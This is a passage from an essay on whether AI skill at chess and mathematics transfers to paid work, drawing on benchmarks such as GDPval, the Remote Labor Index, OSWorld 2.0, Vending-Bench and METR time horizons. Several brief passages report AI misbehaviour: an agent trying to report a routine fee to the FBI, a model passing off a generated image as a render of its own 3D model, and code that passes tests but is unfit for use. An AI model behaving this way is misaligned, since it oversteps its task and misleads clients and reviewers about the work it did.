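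The three models that gained most were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. In the bottom two rows, Llama, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to write out long solutions, gained only 1.4. Perhaps the games mainly taught the base models to work through a problem before answering, which developers would have trained them to do anyway.

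The researchers' study of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. They used another model to look for three habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated the average payoff of a choice in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Working case by case helps with almost any problem, while many mathematical problems involve no payoffs. The old theory about shared elements would predict the same difference.

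The models needed useful feedback to improve. Those that practised against an opponent making random moves did not improve on the tests, and those that faced a fixed opponent improved less than those that played against themselves. A fixed opponent has weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit without learning anything more general.

Chess itself provides a closer parallel to the school experiments. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess, then on games from a tournament between language models, and finally by reinforcement learning, with the chess engine Stockfish evaluating its moves. The model's chess rating, measured with a list of legal moves provided, rose from 1335 to 1776. It also improved on a programming test, a mathematics contest and a set of logic puzzles, while its scores on other tests stayed about the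 same.

The experiment is open to the same objection as the school studies. The model was trained partly by imitating other models' reasoning about chess, and imitating good reasoning might help whatever the subject. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate the same models' reasoning about something else, such as crossword clues, would serve as an active control. The trained model also played much worse without the list of legal moves, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have relied more on memory than on an understanding of strategy.

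Two studies from 2026 help to explain what a language model learns when it practises chess, though neither measures transfer to other subjects. In one, Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters until it beat a much larger one on several chess tests. When they first taught it to name the best move immediately, reinforcement learning made it strong, but its written reasoning often did not match its chosen move. When they first taught it sequences of good moves, it became about as strong and its reasoning did match. This could matter for transfer, because if the written reasoning plays no part in choosing the move, rewarding good moves gives the model little practice at reasoning that it could use elsewhere.

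*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that a model's choice of moves stopped improving during reinforcement learning. The same happened in earlier work, where the limit was well below expert level and researchers traced it to gaps in the model's chess knowledge before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning did reduce illegal moves and stop false announcements of checkmate. It seems to make a model more reliable at using its existing knowledge, and that reliability may transfer to other tasks more easily than chess knowledge would.

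### Training language models on mathematics

The most careful comparison starts from mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematical problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitation, reproducing correct solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded its own attempts when the final answer was right. Each then took four tests in mathematics, four that need other kinds of reasoning, and four that need little reasoning. The averages, in per cent, were:

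| Type of test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

Both copies became much better at mathematics and ended up nearly equal at it, but their results on other tests differed. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved from 29.7 to 40.6 on a programming test and from 69.2 to 70.0 on a test of following instructions. The copy trained by imitation fell from the same starting scores to 21.9 and 42.3. An employer who compared only their mathematics would miss these differences.

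The transfer was smaller and less even than the averages suggest. About two thirds of the improvement in other reasoning from reinforcement learning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Such a low starting score suggests the base model often failed to answer in the required form, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to do that. Across the other three tests, the average score rose by about 9.5 points with reinforcement learning and by less than one point with imitation. On a test of medical knowledge, reinforcement learning raised the score by only 2.6 points.

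Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity and choice of words before and after training. Imitation changed both more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also affected many words unrelated to the problem. A likely reason is that imitation pulls the model towards somebody else's way of writing, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own text and so can make good attempts more common without changing much else.

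The researchers found a similar difference among more than 20 existing models. Most models that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere, but those trained by reinforcement learning usually transferred better than those trained by imitation. The existing models also differed in size, design and training data, so the experiment on Qwen3-14B is better evidence that the training method caused the difference.

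Training on mathematics can therefore improve other abilities, at least in models of this size. But how much they improve depends on the training method and can't be inferred from the mathematics score. The tests were also short exercises that supplied all the information needed, so none required a model to ask a client a question or keep a project going for a month.

### What chess ratings reveal about other abilities

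Scores on different AI benchmarks can be correlated because newer or larger models tend to be better at everything. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated in a similar way, because both grow with age, but teaching a child words will not make their feet grow. A model's score in chess or mathematics can therefore help predict its score on another task, even if training it in chess or mathematics would not improve that other score.

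Chess is a partial exception. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had leading general models play one another in February 2026 without any tools. Each pair played 40 games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 933, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had only 236. These ratings apply only within the tournament and are not comparable with human ones. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two players, the standard formula for the share of points that A should win is

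$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1,089 points below Gemini at chess, so it should score about one point in every 530 games between them. Yet programmers considered Claude one of the best models for their work at the time.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that such weak play may occur because developers rarely give chess data much weight when they train a general model, even though there is plenty of it. Chollet's argument would suggest that a company could presumably raise its model's chess rating by giving that data more weight, without making the model any better at programming.

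Other results do link chess with general reasoning. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested 44 models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The 15 models with special training in reasoning won 45.4% of their games on average, while the other 29 won 0.7%. Most of that training was in mathematics and programming, so some skill may have carried over to chess. However, much of the gap came from how well the models followed instructions. The ordinary models lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the rules of the exchange, for example by failing to name a valid move, compared with 24.4% for the reasoning models. The two groups also differed in more than their training in reasoning, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that trained copies of one model differently.

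### One general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists have long studied why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Their main tool is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. In the simplest version, a model's score on benchmark $j$ is

$$z_j=\lambda_j g+e_j$$

where $g$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and $e_j$ is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. If all scores are on a common scale, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ should be $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. For example, if every $\lambda$ were 0.89, every correlation would be about 0.79. If tests of paid work also depended on some ability of their own, they would correlate with one another more strongly than this formula allows, and the analysis would need a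 second factor.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for such a factor in public leaderboard data from 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two settings as two configurations. Zhu classed four benchmarks as economic because they imitate paid work or the use of software tools. One of these is GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The other eight included tests of academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

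Every pair of the twelve benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The largest pattern in the scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation, as much as 9.53 benchmarks would separately. Zhu compared the patterns with those in random numbers to decide how many to count as factors. On the same scale, the largest pattern in random numbers would rarely exceed 1.79, and the second largest would rarely exceed 1.57. The second pattern in the real scores reached only 0.91, so the rule Zhu had set in advance allowed one factor and no separate economic one.

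When Zhu went beyond this rule and extracted three factors, after allowing for release dates, all four economic benchmarks fell mainly on the same factor. But a test of broad knowledge and another programming test also fell on it, so "economic" would be too narrow a name for it.

Zhu then tested whether several factors could predict an economic score better than one overall average. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. Three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The gain was slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks,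 so it is not evidence of a special ability needed for paid work.

This is the best evidence for using academic tests to predict economic ones, but it has limits. The eleven benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three economic ones, so Zhu did not test whether academic scores are enough by themselves. No benchmark in the set was about chess or devoted to mathematics. Most importantly, Zhu predicted only benchmark scores and had no data on whether the models finished real projects, satisfied customers or earned anyone money.

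A curve based on release date alone also accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of dates from every benchmark cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval for this drop included zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that, in older data, the dominant factor in benchmark scores was largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation in that data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for size.

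Performance on mathematics and office tasks can be correlated because general progress improves both, and a forecaster can use that correlation whether or not either skill helps the other. If every new model has been better at both, the next one probably will be too. The forecast becomes unreliable when developers concentrate on one benchmark, because that score can then rise while the other skill stays the same. It also does not apply to a specialised system like Stockfish, which was not one of the models that improved at both.

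### Linking progress in games to occupations

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked progress in games and other fields of AI to particular occupations. They introduced the approach in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018) and developed it in a 2021 paper. The later version links ten applications of AI, including abstract strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition and translation, to 52 human abilities, ranging from deductive reasoning to a steady hand. The abilities come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

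The link comes from a survey. The researchers asked online workers whether each application was related to each ability, and took the share who said yes, $x_{ij}$, as the strength of the connection between application $i$ and ability $j$. Adding up the ten applications gives the exposure of an ability, $A_j=\sum_i x_{ij}$. O*NET rates how important each ability is in occupation $k$, $I_{jk}$, and what level of it the work requires, $L_{jk}$. The exposure of the occupation is then a weighted average:

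$$\text{Exposure}_k=\frac{\sum_j L_{jk}I_{jk}A_j}{\sum_j L_{jk}I_{jk}}$$

As an invented example, suppose there were only two abilities, deductive reasoning with an exposure of 6 and a steady hand with an exposure of 2. If their weights were 20 and 1 for an accountant, the accountant's exposure would be $(20\times6+1\times2)/21\approx5.8$. A plasterer with weights of 6 and 14 would have an exposure of 3.2.

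In the actual results, accountants, actuaries and judges were among the most exposed to AI, and dancers and fitness instructors among the least. The method applies one published rule to hundreds of occupations, and its broad division between desk work and physical work looks sensible. The paper also makes clear that its measure of exposure does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them.

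However, the method assumes the transfer that the experiments try to measure. If most people in the survey believe that chess is related to deductive reasoning, progress at chess raises the measured exposure of every job that needs deductive reasoning. The chess engine Stockfish would count towards the exposure of judges, although it cannot read a sentence. The O*NET abilities describe people, who are usually good at other kinds of deduction if they are good at one. Chess engines show that this need not be true of machines. The formula also leaves out whether the machine has access to the facts that a job depends on.

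The choice of applications also makes a large difference. The 2021 version weights all ten equally, so strategy games count as much as language. In 2023, the same authors counted only progress in language models, and telemarketers moved to the top of the list, followed by several kinds of university teacher.

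## How AI performs on tests built from paid work

Researchers can test a model on pieces of paid work and have people in the trade judge the results, instead of inferring from chess which jobs it could do. Several groups have built benchmarks this way since 2025. Each benchmark includes some features of a real job and leaves out others, so comparing their scores gives some idea of which features are hard for AI.

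### Office work with a full brief

OpenAI's benchmark of office work, named after gross domestic product, is described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report or a set of slides. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task. Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise one example in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote in a spreadsheet. The model gets the customer's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant health standards on the web.

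No program can reliably grade such work, so OpenAI had other professionals from the same occupation do it. They compared an expert's work with a model's, both unlabeled, and chose the better one or called a tie. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three people graded every attempt, so grading one model took 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time. In contrast, a single program checked the whole Riemann proof in under half an hour. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

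In the first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work that won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 the following month. A later variant, GDPval-AA, compares models only with each other, so its ratings do not show how a model compares with a person. Vellum, a software company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1853 points and Fable 5 at 1723. If the points work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5.1's work about 68% of the time.

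Some of the early failures were easy to fix. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and look at its files as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A small part of the later improvement may come from tasks that became easier as time passed. Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

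In a GDPval task, as in a formal proof, the model gets a full brief, delivers one finished product and deals with nobody else. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on communication, private software or a lot of tacit knowledge, and models did worse when it removed some of the context from the requests. But unlike a proof, the work has no exact rules or automatic check, and the graders considered layout and style as well as correctness. The high scores therefore suggest that the lack of exact rules and automatic checks alone no longer keeps AI from producing good office documents.

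### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test made of 240 whole projects, most of which clients had bought from freelancers. The researchers paid the freelancers for the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a third wanted floor plans and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

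For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best system on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Among failed projects, 45.6% had poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video broke off early. In others, the design of a house changed from one view to the next. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and data collection.

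Four months later the best score on GDPval was 74%, while the best on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. The kind of work probably explains this gap better than the length of the projects, since models' success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Missing facts cannot explain it, because both tests supply a complete brief. The Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards images, video and three-dimensional models, partly because its makers chose work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. A designer has to see that a ring looks clumsy and know how to fix it in specialised software. Sight is one of the ancient skills Moravec thought would be hard to reproduce, and no simple program can score a ring's appearance, so the gap fits both explanations for AI's early success at chess and proof.

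Real freelance work is also harder in ways the test leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Even a score of 100% would therefore not measure how well a system handles a customer who keeps changing the brief.

### Better tools and newer models

A low score might reflect poor equipment or an old model more than the difficulty of the work. Brand and Burnham raised this objection about the first results on the Remote Labor Index, when most models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, each model had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent that criticised its work before submission, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

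| System | Projects completed | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | Original |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | Its maker's own agent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | More software and time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Cowork agent |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026, usually $50 a project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026, usually $50 a project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026, $150 a project |

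The objection is partly right, because the best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, from around six projects to around 38. But better equipment alone was not enough, since Opus 4.5 was newer than the first models and had more time and software, yet gained little. In July 2026 Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 with the same tools. Its budget was larger, though mainly because each word it processed cost more. No model has published scores under both the old and the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better equipment.

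The best model with the best tools still failed on about five projects in six. Its engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety judged that the crude prongs holding the stone would keep it from passing as professional work.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The developers adjusted the judge until its scores for older models matched the human ones, then used it on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models well, but its pass rates for both were more than twice the human ones.

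In the bathroom task, the client wanted realistic pictures based on a three-dimensional model of the room. GPT-5.5 made a crude model, then produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead of from the model. An evaluator will miss this unless they open the model in the right software and compare it with the picture. Checking this kind of work therefore takes many of the same skills as doing it, whereas a program can check a proof without being able to find one.

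### Operating a computer

Office workers usually have to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, recreates some of this difficulty by placing the necessary files among duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, and an AI model marks the answers against a list of points. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, although Brand and Burnham note that the test's makers had revised tasks to make them harder for AI.

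OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, shows how much the choice of task matters. Epoch AI describes its tasks as simple ones, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best model completed about 12% of them in 2024. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed several models at around 85% on a revised version. Epoch AI warns that the tasks have changed, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

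The same research group, XLANG Lab, then built a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a tutorial for an old reimbursement website, finds the right amount on messy receipts, traces the order through email and bank records, and gets an employee's details from an earlier report. While the agent works, a new email changes the task, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

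An AI model plays the user and reveals a fixed set of facts only when the agent asks for them. Such tasks therefore restore hidden information, changing conditions and another person. They are still checked mostly automatically, by programs that inspect the final state of the files and websites. AI judges contribute 11.5% of the total score.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on the revised original test. It did earn 54.8% of the available credit on the new one, since the average task has about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports full completion, which requires passing all of them. The two measures can differ greatly. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with 95% probability, independently of the others, it would pass them all only

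$$0.95^{27}\approx0.25$$

or 25% of the time. Partial credit is a fair measure of progress, but an employer who receives an expense claim with the wrong bank account still has to fix it.

The agents could click buttons and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed emails that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. XLANG Lab found that agents did worst when they had to find unstated facts and keep track of them. This is good evidence that gathering information is a separate difficulty, though the tasks only approximate office work. About 90% of the tasks came from a small team that learned about each field from tutorials, documentation and online discussions.

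Agents then improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 the model earned 72.6% of the credit, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 65.7% in about 75 minutes. These figures cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so they are not comparable with June's 54.8%. They also include partial credit, so they don't show how many tasks Astra finished. OpenAI also says Astra is better at asking a question when the answer could change the result, and at continuing with other work until the user replies. Both were among the main weaknesses of the earlier agents.

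Results are similar on Agents' Last Exam, a broader test. It has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents use real software, and programs or AI judges compare the resulting files with hidden reference answers. OpenAI reports scores of 59.3% for Astra and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5.

### Running a small business

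In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. A bad order in the first month can still hurt its results months later. The agent does not get complete instructions, and its work does not produce a single product that somebody can inspect. But the simulation gives it a definite score in dollars, whereas a café owner may also care about time off.

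In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. It was much less reliable than that average suggests. In its worst run it sold nothing, and in another it treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

Andon Labs later introduced a version that lasts a simulated year. Agentpedia, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from June, gives final balances of $5,680 for Claude Fable 5 and $5,787 for Opus 4.8. Balances in a simulation like this vary a good deal from run to run, so the $107 difference means little. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, but it shows no similar improvement at selling snacks. It did best in the simulation when Anthropic set it to think hard rather than as hard as possible.

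In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a version of Claude run a real shop, selling snacks and other goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Claude gave discounts when staff pressed for them, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15. By December newer models with better tools and stricter procedures were mostly making a profit. But journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked the AI running a similar machine into giving away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

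The journalists looked for weaknesses, as a chess opponent does, but they could also use lies and forged documents. A simulation includes such tactics only if its designers think of them. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where AI managers make the decisions and human staff do the physical work. These tests are the closest to a real job but the slowest to yield evidence, because one café produces one set of accounts a year.

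### Time horizons and messy tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied more directly how the features of a task affect success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated it by fitting a curve:

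$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's David Rein explained that figure in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast. At an 80% success rate, however, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 27 minutes.

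Like proofs, most of these tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, so Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, worth one point each. These include whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the situation changes by itself, whether the solver has to seek out information, whether it has to coordinate with others in real time, and whether the scoring is left unexplained. Many of these apply to running a café but not to proving a theorem.

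Messier tasks were harder for AI. Among tasks that take people equally long, each extra point on a 16-point messiness scale lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. The tasks averaged only 3.2 points, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. If the trend continued in a straight line, the success rate would be about 47 percentage points lower at a score of 9 than at 3.2, but the study had too few very messy tasks to show whether it continues.

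Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This suggests that, within the range METR studied, messiness delays progress rather than stopping it altogether. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that METR's paper discusses how its tasks differ from real work, but that people who cite the headline trend often overlook this.

METR estimated how long such a delay might be for one kind of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which calculated horizons from other organisations' benchmarks. In programming, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so at one doubling every four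 months, computer use would be about two years behind. The rapid rise in scores on the original OSWorld tasks over the following year is consistent with such a gap. The same estimate would not work for self-driving cars, which improved more slowly.

The time-horizon method also depends on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, and in freelance work they are not. The Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons for the Remote Labor Index for this reason. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

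By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Few tasks were long enough that the model failed them, so one more success or failure could change the estimate greatly.

High reliability is even harder to measure. METR (2026) calculated that finding a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Many jobs need this much reliability. A payroll clerk who paid one employee in a hundred the wrong amount every month would soon lose the job, but METR could not use its test to distinguish that clerk from one who made no mistakes.

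### Code that passes its tests

Programming is the paid work for which automatic scores are most common, so METR checked what those scores don't measure. In August 2025, it reported on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but none of it was ready to use. The code often lacked adequate tests of its own or did not follow the project's conventions, and a person would have needed roughly half an hour to fix each version that passed.

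A larger METR study in March 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. People who maintain the original projects reviewed solutions by several AI models. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their rejecting some human-written solutions to the same problems. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code.

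These studies measure part of the difference between a well-structured task and the job that contains it. A maintainer wants code that other people can understand and change for years, and automatic tests do not measure that. A formal proof can also be correct but hard to understand, as the people who prepared a more readable version of the Riemann proof recognised. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can ignore this problem, but a company that has to maintain software cannot ignore code that is hard to understand.

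### Thousands of tasks across the economy

If messy work or the lack of an automatic check created a sharp divide, AI should improve at some kinds of work and not at others. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for this pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They took more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. In the title, "crashing waves" are sudden leaps in a narrow set of tasks, and "rising tides" are gradual improvement in most tasks at once.

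Mertens and colleagues found that models mostly improved gradually across a broad range of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded around 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by summer 2025. If the trend continues, they expect the best models to succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most such tasks by 2030.

This is the strongest evidence here against dividing work into kinds that AI can and cannot learn. The study covers far more occupations than GDPval, and people who know the work judged the results. But the researchers included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the results cannot show whether AI is improving faster at text-based work than at other work. They also set a lower standard than the Remote Labor Index, which requires work at least as good as a paid professional's. The workers judged whether the result was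 minimally sufficient, and an adequate first draft of a letter can be useful to an employer without being ready to send.

Developers also build and test AI agents for some kinds of work far more than others. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to all 1,016 occupations in the US classification. They found that agent development centres on programming, while most employment and pay are in other fields. They recommend that new benchmarks cover more occupations, use more realistic tasks and score individual parts of the work, not only the final result.

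This imbalance can bias an average of benchmark scores in either direction. Programming has quick automatic tests and resembles proof more than most jobs do, so an average dominated by it probably makes AI look more capable of other paid work than it is. But some occupations may look difficult for AI mainly because few developers have tried to train it for them. The Remote Labor Index was an early attempt to measure neglected work such as animation and product design, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% within a year of its publication.

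## What happened to chess players, mathematicians and other workers

Tests built from paid work measure whether AI can do a task, but not what happens to the people who used to do it. The only direct evidence of that comes from real occupations. Chess has the longest record because machines overtook the best human players nearly thirty years ago.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In *On chess and mathematics*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician and national chess master, describes human chess as being in excellent condition after Deep Blue's victory. Fans soon lost interest in matches between people and computers, and they hardly follow games between two computers, although computers play far better than people. They still watch grandmasters and care who is best. Amateur play boomed online during the covid pandemic and now flourishes online and over the board.

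Chess engines have changed how people play. Grandmasters use them to find new openings, which weaker players then copy. Free phone programs are so strong that players treat their evaluations as the truth, which makes opponents less likely to analyze their games together afterward. Cheating has become more of a problem, though it is fairly contained.

Correspondence chess, in which players take days or weeks over a move, fared much worse. Organisers cannot stop players from consulting engines at home, so the rules allow it. In the 2022 world championship, 17 players met one another once each, playing 136 games in total. Aleksander Dronov died during the tournament, and his opponents received wins in his ten unfinished games. The other 126 games were all draws. Those ten opponents shared the title with 8½ points out of 16, half a point ahead of the six players who had already finished their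 games against Dronov.

Centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, died out in the late 2010s. Players were free to add their own judgement to the engine's, but it seems to have made little difference. This is discouraging for anyone who expects people to remain useful partners of a much stronger machine. But if perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as these results suggest, even a brilliant partner cannot improve on a draw against a good engine, whereas a team that designs bathrooms has no such limit on how good its work can be.

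Ordinary chess still thrives and correspondence chess does not, but machines are equally good at both, so their skill does not explain the difference. Organisers can mostly keep engines out of a game that lasts a few hours, but not out of one that lasts for months.

### Why chess may be a poor precedent

Häggström concluded that mathematicians probably can't expect the same happy outcome as chess players, though chess and mathematics are alike in several ways. Both reward systematic thinking combined with an occasional creative idea, and require a sense of which possibilities to ignore. Both also have clear rules, which some people enjoy as a refuge from the rest of social life.

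People pay for chess and mathematics for different reasons. In the late 1990s a teammate, Mats Eriksson, urged Häggström to work harder at chess. Häggström replied that chess and mathematics were about equally enjoyable, but only mathematics had brought him academic posts and a good salary. Estimates often put the number of players who earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees below a hundred. Several thousand more get by on a mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. Far more people make a good living from mathematics, mainly through teaching and research.

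Chess exists because people like to play it and watch others play it, so handing the game over to machines would defeat that purpose. Society supports mathematics mainly because engineers, scientists and economists use it. Someone crossing a bridge wants it to stay up and does not much care whether a person or a machine did the mathematics. Häggström argues that if AI produces better mathematics at a lower price, society will have little reason to pay people to do it.

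One objection is that governments also fund pure mathematics with no obvious use. Häggström thinks this funding would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole were not so useful. Another objection is that mathematics is an art whose beauty requires a human audience. Häggström compares this with the case for subsidising opera, which taxpayers already find elitist. The audience for a beautiful new proof is even smaller, because often only specialists in one subfield can appreciate it.

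A better reply starts from the premise that society pays for usefulness. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that society used to need mathematically trained people to build complex systems and will now need them to keep people in charge of those systems. If everyone defers to a machine's output, nobody can govern it. Braverman, a Princeton professor, adds that the US has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so supporting them costs little. The need for human control is a good reason to keep teaching mathematics to many people, but a weaker reason to pay them to prove new theorems, unless proving theorems is the best way to learn the necessary judgement.

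Most paid work is closer to mathematics than to chess, in that the result matters more than who produces it. For example, a client wants an accurate tax return or a working website. A café is a mixed case, since some regulars come for the coffee and others to chat with the owner.
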